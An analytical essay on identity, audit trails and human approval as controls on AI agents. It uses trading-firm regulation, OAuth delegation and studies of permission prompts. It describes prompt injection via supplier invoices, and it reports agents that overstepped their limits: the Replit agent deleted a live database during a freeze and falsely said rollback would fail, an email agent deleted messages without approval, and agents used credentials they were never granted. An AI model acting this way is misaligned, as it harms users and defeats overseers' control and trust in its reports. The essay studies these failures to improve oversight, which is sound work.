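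Knight lacked several simple controls. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, and it had no firm-wide capital limit that could block further orders. The account where the unexplained positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to order entry. Staff had to watch the main risk screen, which did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. They had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight did cap prices at 9.5 percent away from the market, but the cap did not apply to these orders because they had come in before the opening.

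Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other programs could make similar errors.

The SEC brought the case against the firm alone. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The order refers to the technician who missed the server only as "one of Knight's technicians". The chief executive's annual certification was defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed.

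Nobody at Knight intended or foresaw the trades, but this made no difference to the outcome, because the market access rule requires a firm's controls to be "reasonably designed". An investigator can judge that from documents and code, whereas the judges in *Quoine* had to work out what a programmer had in mind. The SEC did find the violation wilful, but in securities law that means only that someone with a duty knew what he was doing, even if he didn't know he was breaking a rule.

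The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the rollout could have prevented the episode, and that proper limits at the router would have reduced the harm from the earlier mistakes. This is one settled case, though, so it cannot show how well such controls work at firms that have them.

### Approving the code instead of the act

The invoice company has a second person review each large payment. A trading firm instead has a second person review each new version of the program and uses automatic limits to control the orders. Knight released its code without that review and had few automatic limits in place.

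The European rules show how many controls were needed to replace the manager. Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must set limits on the number of instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it may use. Each order then passes through price collars and caps on value and volume. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

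Individual approval remains only for the few orders that the controls block but the firm still wants to send. The firm may send such an order only in exceptional cases, after the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it.

For software releases, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) recommends using testers who are independent of the developers, keeping old versions of the code, starting new strategies in a small pilot, and writing a plain summary of what each algorithm is for, so that compliance staff can understand its purpose without first reading the code. These are suggestions, and FINRA warned that no supervision programme will foresee every failure.

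Approving a release can replace approving each action only if the approver can tell from the release, within limits, what the program will do. For that, the code must stay the same until the next release, tests must cover most of what the program might do, and the possible actions must be few enough for someone to write limits for them.

### What carries over to an agent

Fixed code is the requirement that an agent meets least well. The company can freeze much of the agent, including its standing instructions, its list of tools and, if the supplier allows, the version of the model, and put all of that through change control. But the script that matched one invoice to two purchase orders was new code running against the accounts, and no release contained it. The company could have a developer read each script before it runs, but that would bring back approval of individual acts, with the delay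 that automation was supposed to remove. It could also forbid scripts, in which case the agent would do less and the old arrangement would fit it better.

The trading rules have the same problem. Under FINRA's notice, a code change that affects the logic of an algorithm's strategy, such as a change to its benchmark index, is generally a significant modification. A trading agent that rewrote its strategy code while trading would seem to be making such a modification, which only a registered Securities Trader may make. An agent that started following a different index without changing its code would have much the same effect on the market, but it is unclear whether FINRA's definition would cover it.

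The European designation is unique to each "set of code or trading strategy". If a firm gave its agent one designation, it would cover every strategy the agent came up with. If the firm gave each script the agent wrote its own designation, an investigator could tell the scripts apart, but the change record would have no author or approver to list for them.

Some earlier programs also changed between releases. Samuel's checkers program, for example, adjusted its own weights. A trading firm whose model learns from recent prices can treat each retraining as a release and test it. This works when retraining is weekly or nightly, but it is much harder when new logic appears partway through a task and is gone by the end.

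Testing carries over to agents in part. Knight's code was deterministic and still failed, because nobody had retested a function that everyone had forgotten. The European regulation requires firms to check that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended way, and to stress-test their systems every year at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. Those tests suit a program that reads prices and sends orders, but an agent reads invoices, emails and delivery notes written by strangers. Its testers cannot list the kinds of input in advance, so they cannot test one example of each.

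Testers can estimate an agent's failure rate. Suppose the company runs its agent on 3,000 past invoices and never sees it split a payment. By a standard approximation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At 200 invoices a day, that could mean up to one split payment every five working days on average. The estimate also assumes that next month's invoices will resemble the old ones, which is doubtful if a supplier learns how the agent works and tailors its invoices to it. This evidence may be good enough for a company that can tolerate a few bad payments, and most companies know less about their clerks. But approving a release on this basis means accepting a rate of error, whereas the approver of the older invoice program could trace what would happen to each kind of invoice.

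A known set of actions is the condition an agent can meet best, if the company builds it that way. A trading program can send, change or cancel an order, and every order has a price, a quantity and an instrument, so a price collar works without any knowledge of the strategy. An agent that could reach the market only through the firm's order system would be subject to the same collar. A working limit would have made Knight's losses far smaller, whether an old function or a language model had sent the orders. The invoice agent's payments also have amounts and recipients, so a daily cap on payments to each supplier would work like a trading firm's limit on orders over a short period.

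Value limits are harder to apply when the same agent can also send email or run scripts, because an email has no obvious maximum value. A stop switch also does less in an office than on an exchange. The European version cancels orders that have not yet gone through, but a stop switch can't recall a message that has already reached a supplier. Whether limits on actions could play a larger role depends on how many of an agent's actions have something measurable to limit.

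### What financial regulators have said since 2025

Regulators have so far applied the existing rules and flagged where they may not fit. In December 2025, FINRA's annual oversight report warned that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, or beyond what the user intended or had authority to allow. For generative AI more broadly, the report's suggestions include keeping logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was used and when, and having people regularly review the results, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Tracking the model version adapts the earlier practice of archiving code. Investigators can use it to identify which model was running, but they need the logs to see what the model did with a particular order.

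The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that in January 2026 FINRA distinguished agents from traditional automation by their ability to plan and act "without predefined rules or continuous human intervention". FINRA's 2015 description of trading algorithms had rested on pre-programmed instructions. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes, but this does not settle who must register when an agent designs the strategy.

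The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has leaned more towards adapting existing controls. In February 2026 it published a briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading that also touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is non-binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms can use two existing duties to show that they control AI: the annual self-assessment of their trading systems, and the requirement that compliance staff understand at least in general how those systems work. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

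JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports ESMA's view that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of the order, apart from routing and post-trade processing, and that human intervention does not change this. A firm whose agent proposed only the price, leaving a trader to submit the order, would still need the limits, the tests and the designated person who authorises each release. That person would be authorising an agent whose next price nobody had specified in advance. Under the briefing, the firm should be able to explain how the AI affects that price.

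## What does an agent's identity prove?

European transaction reports can name an algorithm because the name leads to a set of code, and the change records show who wrote and approved that code. Companies are now naming their agents too. How much an investigator can learn from an agent's name depends first on how the agent got into the system.

Suppose the clerk still starts the invoice agent every morning, and on one run it makes the two payments to the packaging supplier. It could have logged in as the clerk, used a service account that other programs share, or had its own identity with a record that it was acting for her. The payments system would log the first payment in one of these three forms:

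```
14:07:31 user=clerk07 post_payment PO-7731 4600.00 ok
14:07:31 user=svc-finance post_payment PO-7731 4600.00 ok
14:07:31 user=clerk07 actor=finance/invoice-agent run=5521 post_payment PO-7731 4600.00 ok
```

### Reading the three lines

An investigator would conclude from the first line that the clerk made the payment, since she would have left the same line before the company had an agent. The second payment may have followed two seconds later, faster than anyone could fill in the form, but that timing would not settle who made it, because clerks also upload payments in batches. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that investigators cannot tell from such a log whether the employee acted, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

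Much of this borrowing happens because it is convenient. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes people running agents on their own computers under their own accounts. An agent that runs this way can reach everything its user can.

The second line points to a program, provided nobody at the company logs in with the service account by hand, but it doesn't identify the program or the clerk. If the older invoice program, a nightly bank transfer and the agent all use the account, the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the address of the machine that sent the request. Someone could also have used a copied key, since a static key works for whoever holds it, and NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The account's recorded owner can answer questions about the nightly transfer but may never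 have heard of the agent.

With the third line, the investigator can conclude that run 5521 of the invoice agent sent the request using the clerk's authority. She can pull up everything else the run did and separate it from the clerk's own work. She still cannot conclude that the clerk wanted two payments, or knew about them.

Some agents' log lines should not name a person. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes two rules in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). An agent doing a task for one person should carry both its own identity and that person's, so that it can do only what both are allowed to do. An agent doing a job for the business, such as sorting support tickets across all customers, should run as itself. If the invoice agent ran all day without anyone starting it, the second rule would apply, and the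 log line would no longer include `clerk07`. The investigator would have to look up the agent's named owner in a register, as with any service account.

### Inside a delegated token

The third log line depends on a token, a small signed message that a program presents with each request. The usual way to make one that names both a person and an agent is in RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), an internet standard. OAuth is the family of standards that lets a program use someone's account without having their password. At the invoice company the exchange would go like this:

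1. The clerk signs in, and the company's login server issues a token that identifies her. The standard calls this the subject token, since she is the person on whose behalf the agent will act.
2. The agent's program obtains a credential of its own, which serves as the actor token.
3. The program sends both to the login server and asks for a new token that works only at the payments system and only for posting payments.
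4. The server checks both credentials and the company's policy on whether this agent may act for this clerk. If everything is in order, it issues the new token with a short life.
5. The payments system checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the permission, then carries out the request and logs both names.

The readable part of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "clerk07",
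  "aud": "payments-system",
  "scope": "payments:post",
  "iat": 1791813900,
  "exp": 1791814500,
  "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" }
}
```

The first field identifies the server that issued the token. `sub` is the subject, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `scope` is what the token permits. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times in seconds. They are 600 apart, so the token lasts ten minutes. `act` identifies the actor, which is the agent.

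The actor token in step 2 can come from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for giving running programs identities without storing passwords in them. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build on SPIFFE, explain that the platform running the agent's program observes things the program cannot choose for itself, such as where it is running and under which service account, and issues a credential on that basis. The credential expires within minutes. To revoke it, the platform stops issuing new ones. Each side of the connection then proves its identity with a certificate, so the payments system doesn't have to trust a name that the agent put in its own message.

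This evidence is strong, but it shows only that the request came from a program the company registered as the invoice agent. A model bought from a supplier usually runs on the supplier's computers, so the platform can observe the program's container but not how the model chose two payments over one.

Using the standard also doesn't guarantee the third log line. RFC 8693 allows impersonation as well as delegation. Under impersonation, the new token contains only the clerk's name, so the receiving system cannot tell the agent from her. The cryptography is better, but the log entry is no more informative than the first line. Even a token with an `act` field helps the investigator only if the payments system logs that field. Most such tokens also work for anyone who holds them. NIST recommends methods that require the sender to prove possession of a matching key, which makes a stolen copy far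 less useful.

### Where the chain loses the person

Agents often start other agents. Suppose the invoice agent hands the hard invoices to a matching agent, which tries combinations of purchase orders and posts the payments itself. The program can repeat the exchange, with the first token as the subject token and the matching agent's credential as the actor token. In the result, one actor sits inside the other:

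```
"sub": "clerk07",
"act": {
  "sub": "finance/matching-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "finance/invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outer actor is the current one, and the inner actor came before it. Under RFC 8693, the payments system must base its decision only on the clerk and the matching agent, and the earlier actors are included for information. A company would therefore violate the standard if it checked the inner names to refuse payments from any chain that began with an agent reading outside email.

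The chain still leads to the clerk here, but it can break in several ordinary ways:

- The invoice agent may pass its own token along instead of exchanging it. The log then names the invoice agent for something the matching agent did, and Thakker warned Help Net Security that forwarding tokens makes every step a place to steal one.
- The matching agent may need a delivery company's tracking service, which accepts only a static key. The delivery company's log will show the key's owner, with no clerk and no agent.
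- The work may wait in a queue overnight. By the time it runs the clerk's token has expired, so the agent either runs under its own identity alone or holds a credential that lasts much longer than ten minutes.

According to NHI Management Group, a trade publisher on machine identities, today's delegation patterns handle one actor standing in for another, but accountability and permissions fragment once agent A calls B and B calls C. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, similarly describes existing standards as adequate for an agent that works inside one organisation's systems for a user who is present, but much less adequate when agents cross organisations, work without a user present, or delegate repeatedly. In a filing to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that identity infrastructure is still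 maturing and does not yet match the fine-grained control people expect.

Engineers are trying to fix these breaks. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a draft specification meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls, so that each step has no more permission than the one before.

A repaired chain would pass the clerk's name and permissions down correctly, but the token would still have no field for what she asked for, and that gap is harder to close. She asked the invoice agent to pay what matched, and the invoice agent's model wrote the matching agent's instructions. She has never seen those instructions and may not know that a matching agent exists. With each step, her name is weaker evidence of what she intended.

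### The same agent, a month later

An agent can keep the same name while almost everything else about it changes. By contrast, an employee who changes departments is still the same person, with the same memory and the same reputation to lose, and an old payroll program stayed the same because the company controlled changes to its code. Four of the changes to an agent matter most.

The model changes when the supplier releases a new version or routes requests to one with little notice. If the company had tested its agent on 3,000 old invoices, those results would be for the previous model. The agent's standing instructions change when someone edits them, and ordinary change control can record that. Its tools also change, including the short descriptions a model reads when deciding which tool to use. Oswal and Cadeddu note that editing such a description changes what an agent does without altering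 any code or package version, and that conventional supply-chain tools don't check these descriptions. The agent's credentials would still work after such an edit.

Memory, the least familiar of the four, consists of notes that some agents keep between tasks. After one successful run, the invoice agent might record that the packaging supplier often bills two orders together and that separate payments clear faster. From then on, it splits that supplier's invoices. No developer released this change and no manager approved it. If the company runs two copies of the agent, only one may have the note, so two agents with the same name could handle the same invoice differently.

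The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, calls part of this problem "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust and authorisation does not. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the group set out to extend its catalogue of credential risks to agents and concluded that it needed a separate one. Agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely, people can copy them in large numbers, and their credentials may outlive them.

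Booth and colleagues ask whether the information that makes up an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed. Task-length identities limit the damage from a stolen credential and keep access from piling up. But the company cannot tell from the record of run 5521 alone that the invoice agent has split payments every Friday since June. An identity that lasts for years would let the company see that pattern and give the owner one lasting identity to be responsible for, but it also risks the standing access and forgotten accounts that companies already have with old scripts.

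A company can give an agent both lasting and temporary identities, just as it issues employee numbers that last for decades and visitors' passes that expire at the end of the day. An invoice agent could have a permanent name for its job and its owner, a new identity for each run, and a record of its configuration during that run. The record could include a fingerprint, which is a short value computed from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and memory, and which changes if any of them does. The record would be less reliable for the supplier's model, because the company can usually record only the version name the supplier reports. An investigator could then check separately whether two payments involved the same job, run or configuration. To compare a payment in June with one in October, the investigator would mostly need to know whether the configuration was the same.

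### Valid identity, unintended act

Even if the company does all of this and every log line is accurate, the agent can still use its access for something nobody wanted. Security researchers call one version of this the confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (1988) by the programmer Norm Hardy.

Hardy told a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a computer with many paying users. The operators let the compiler write to its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The file with customers' billing records was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there and, because it was, let it overwrite the billing records.

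The identity check gave the right answer in that story. The compiler had permissions from both its operators and the user who ran it, and nothing indicated which applied to the file name. Hardy's remedy was to require the user to pass a capability, a reference that carries permission to use the file, instead of a bare name. She could not then have passed on a permission she never had.

The invoice agent is in a similar position because it has the company's permission to pay and reads documents that suppliers write. A line on an invoice could ask for payment in two parts, or to a new bank account. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads that the agent takes as an instruction. Clerks fall for false bank details too, but the problem is harder for a model because the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice both reach it as text, and it can't reliably tell them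 apart. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found broad agreement among responses to a separate NIST request on securing agents that injection through outside content is the leading threat. Some filings cited attacks that got past the defences more than 90 percent of the time when the attacker adapted to them.

Delegated tokens help with part of this. They can limit an agent to actions that both it and the clerk are allowed to take. If the clerk may not change bank details, the agent can't either, whatever the invoice contains. But both may pay $4,600 to an existing supplier, so the token would not block that payment. According to Biometric Update, NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of controls, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

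An agent can misuse its access without an outsider's involvement. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes and runs software based on conversations with users. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, though the agent had reported that a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

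Replit's system recognised the agent correctly, and the agent had access to the database because the work required it. Lemkin declared the freeze only in a conversation, which changed no permissions. The remedy was therefore narrower access, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, even if it doesn't follow its instructions.

A case from February 2026 is harder to fix that way, because deleting was part of the agent's job. TechCrunch reported that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest messages to delete, but not to act until she agreed. It started deleting them anyway, and by her account she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. She thought her instruction had been lost when the software condensed a long history to fit the model's limits. This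 is only her account, but instructions are known to get lost this way. For agents that change a company's infrastructure, Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing a change and applying it. That would have helped Yue, though someone would have had to approve the second step.

An agent can also hold working credentials that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Biometric Update reports that they found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. Unlike in the Replit and email cases, nobody had granted the agents this access, but a system that checked only whether the credential worked would have treated all three cases alike.

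### Joiners, movers and leavers

Company directories, the central lists of who has access to what, are organized around employment. When someone joins, the personnel department creates a record, which is used to set up their accounts. Those accounts change when the person changes jobs and close when they leave. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that this arrangement does not work for agents, which have no such lifecycle. An agent may exist for a single task, and anyone who can call an API can create one. They expect that if a person has to register each agent first, the step will either be skipped or become the bottleneck that drives people to run agents outside the controls.

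Quarterly access reviews are a poor fit for agents that start many short-lived sub-agents. If the invoice agent started three sub-agents for each of 200 invoices a day, the company would create 600 identities daily and about 36,000 in a quarter of 60 working days. No manager could usefully confirm at the quarterly review that each one still needed its access, and the identities would all have expired anyway. *Who Governs the Machine?* reports that there are already more than 80 machine identities for every human one, though that count includes service accounts and API tokens as well as agents.

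Oswal and Cadeddu's argument is strongest against personnel directories, but companies stopped relying on those alone for software long ago. They can review each kind of agent, with its owner and permissions, instead of every run. SPIFFE already works this way, since one registration covers every program that fits its description. Oswal and Cadeddu themselves say that it suits agents far better than personnel directories do. Their stronger objection concerns agents that nobody registered. If an employee gives her password to an agent she found online, that agent appears in no register, and better tokens for registered agents don't make it visible.

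In February, Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST demonstration of existing standards on agents inside organisations. The standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and one for creating and removing accounts across systems. The proposal sets aside outside agents from untrusted sources, to which the directory argument applies most strongly. Booth and colleagues also asked how to handle authority that one party delegates to another, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's.

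The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has since published a summary of the comments on the February paper and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI.) In September the centre outlined a demonstration with agents that help develop and release software, according to FedScoop. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten tenets. As Biometric Update summarises them, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, its access should be temporary and revocable, and its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. A practice guide with working examples is still to come.

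Even the responses that favour existing standards don't fully settle when an agent must be linked to a person. SpruceID (2026), a vendor of identity software, recommends adapting the assurance levels NIST uses for human logins and keeping clear ties to human actors "in scenarios that require it", but companies would have to work out which scenarios those are. A reader's comment under NIST's August post puts the opposing view more bluntly, saying that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, though the same is true of employees.

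### A login never proved intention either

Defenders of the existing controls can fairly argue that identity checks never proved what a user intended, so agents have not taken that proof away. A password shows only that someone knew the password. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign intruders used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The forged tokens passed the checks even though the real users had done nothing.

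The argument holds for access. Payment systems have never checked why someone wants a payment posted, and they can check an agent's token as well as a clerk's password, or better, because the token expires in minutes.

An agent's identity is weaker evidence in an investigation. When the clerk split the invoice herself, the log didn't show why, but she had done it knowingly and the auditor could ask her. If an agent split it, the clerk may have told it to split large invoices, its script may have found two orders and paid them separately, the invoice may have contained text asking for two payments, or the agent may have followed a note in its memory. The log line is the same in all four cases, but only in the first did anyone at the company intend the split. In the others, the clerk can truthfully say that she asked the agent to pay what matched, but that doesn't explain why it split the invoice.

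A manager who tells a clerk to clear the invoices by Friday doesn't know how she will do it, but an auditor can question both of them. If an agent does the clerk's work, the auditor's next source after the manager is a record of the run. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. Two industry coalitions told NIST, in comments that Kotz reports, that records should clearly separate human intent from agent execution. A token can already name the person and the agent separately. If a company also stored the person's instruction with the token, an auditor could compare what the person asked for with what the agent did.

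When employees routinely let agents use their logins, those logins become weaker evidence of what the employees themselves did. A clerk who deliberately split a payment to avoid her manager can blame the agent, and the auditor can't use the first log line to contradict her. An honest clerk can't use it to clear herself either. Giving the agent its own identity won't show what the agent was for or why it acted, but it would let the company keep relying on the clerk's login as evidence of what the clerk did.

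## Does human approval still work as a check?

Giving an agent its own identity lets the company tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. When the manager approves a $7,400 payment to the packaging supplier, the log records her account name, and the company takes this to mean that a second person saw the payment, understood it and agreed to it. That was a fairly safe inference when she got a few requests a week, each with the paperwork attached.

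Agents produce many more requests than people do, often in a form that is hard to read. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Before a risky step, the agent shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to allow one specific action. The programmer who answers it usually also gave the agent its task, so this is a weaker check than a manager approving a clerk's request. The evidence still shows how well people check an agent's actions one at a time.

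### One dangerous command

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no harm.

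Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic compared them with its "auto mode", in which a language-model classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

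Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that stopped a command if either check rejected it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

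People add little to the classifier partly because they catch little on their own. Even if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, the two together would have caught only about 90.5 percent. Their errors also overlap, since testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. Combining the results this way assumes that people would behave the same with a classifier screening commands first. They might relax further, or they might look harder because they saw fewer prompts.

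Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making that product the default. The testers had little at stake because the code wasn't theirs. Each saw only one planted command, so the study measures alertness to a rare event and can't show whether people improve after a scare. "Clearly dangerous" commands also favor a classifier built to detect danger. The fall from 17 to 5 percent may be partly because testers who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later sample. These limits don't seem enough to explain the gap between 14 and 89 percent, but the same people might have done much better on their own company's systems.

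### What the approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone can't prove that nobody reads the prompts, though it is cited as proof. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The 97 percent looks bad when compared with a test in which people refused a planted dangerous command about 5 percent of the time late in a session. Users in general refuse 3 percent of all prompts, most of which are harmless. The comparison is loose because the two groups are different, but a reviewer who refused dangerous commands about as rarely as prompts overall would hardly be telling the two apart.

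Many users no longer answer prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. According to a summary of other Anthropic research in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's researchers read this as a shift from approving each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible way to supervise work that a person can undo, but it is less useful when the agent is deleting email, as Summer Yue found.

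Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm and found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions where people approved actions by hand, against 2.4 percent in auto mode. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the comparison would make auto mode look safer than it is. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

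On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the built-in default on every plan with version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Where people did better

Older research on automation offers explanations for such results, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to agents. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are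 least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence is about other kinds of software.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the fatigue argument. In its model, extra prompts help up to a point and then reduce what the reviewer catches. The paper tested this only in simulation, on 125 actions with language models standing in for people, so it describes the general pattern but doesn't give a usable number of prompts per day.

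People do much better in some settings. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through one simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

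The task was easier in important ways. Seven of the 18 requests were suspect, so a participant who checked them would soon find one. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. Nobody got close to 50 prompts, and the average participant spent 142 seconds on the whole day's requests, or about eight seconds per decision.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes either. Thirty of 34 participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan measures whether an action went beyond the task, but a person can reasonably welcome help she hadn't thought to request. Approval exists partly to allow such help, just as the manager at the invoice company may agree to something that no rule covers.

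In Yan's second group, a model reviewed all 18 actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participant to decide. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and three legitimate ones. Participants blocked 53.9 percent of the flagged unrequested actions and approved the rest, though some presumably wanted the lounge pass. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed. Human review added almost nothing to the classifier in Anthropic's data, and in Yan's it weakened the model's check on unrequested actions.

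Asking less often didn't make people choosier. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them, and blocked only about 40 percent of unrequested actions overall. In 56 cases, participants got a prompt for something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of these. Yan can't say why, but people who have just written the rules may feel that the boundaries are already in place. All three groups reported feeling in control.

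The study had no real money or data at stake. Its author also added people to the third group after random assignment, though the result held in the original sample.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also found some benefit from supervision. On web pages with manipulative designs, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, though they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than people working alone did. An approver can therefore be useful without understanding much, if she is willing to say no and saying no is easy. It is harder for a manager who rejects a supplier's invoice on a hunch, because she has to explain the decision to the supplier.

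### What reviewers think they are doing

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People are poor judges of how closely they check, so these answers probably overstate their care. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they had expected, so their sincere approval didn't cover what the agent did.

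*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence and performance of 36 people doing programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that failed a visible check, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect or misread evidence of it.

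The invoice agent's split payment is a silent defect. If the company made the agent ask the manager before every payment, whatever the amount, it would first ask her to allow $4,600 against one purchase order, then $2,800 against another. Both orders exist and both amounts are right, so she would approve both, however alert she was. A prompt that read "one invoice for $7,400, no matching order, pay in two parts?" would give her a reason to refuse. Whoever writes the prompt decides which facts reach the approver, and if the agent's program builds it from a single tool call, she will see only the facts in that call.

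### Approving the plan instead

Claude Code can also show its user a plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, the users who approve 97 percent of prompts reject 39 percent of these plans. This suggests that people can review an agent's work when they are asked about it at the right level of detail. A plan comes once, at a natural pause, and explains in sentences what the agent intends to do, while a prompt interrupts the work, often with a line of code whose effect depends on earlier steps.

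A user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily spotted a hazard, though. She may want a different design or have forgotten to mention something. To measure how well reviewers catch hazards, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people find it. The 39 percent does show that people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, which the approval rate for prompts doesn't show.

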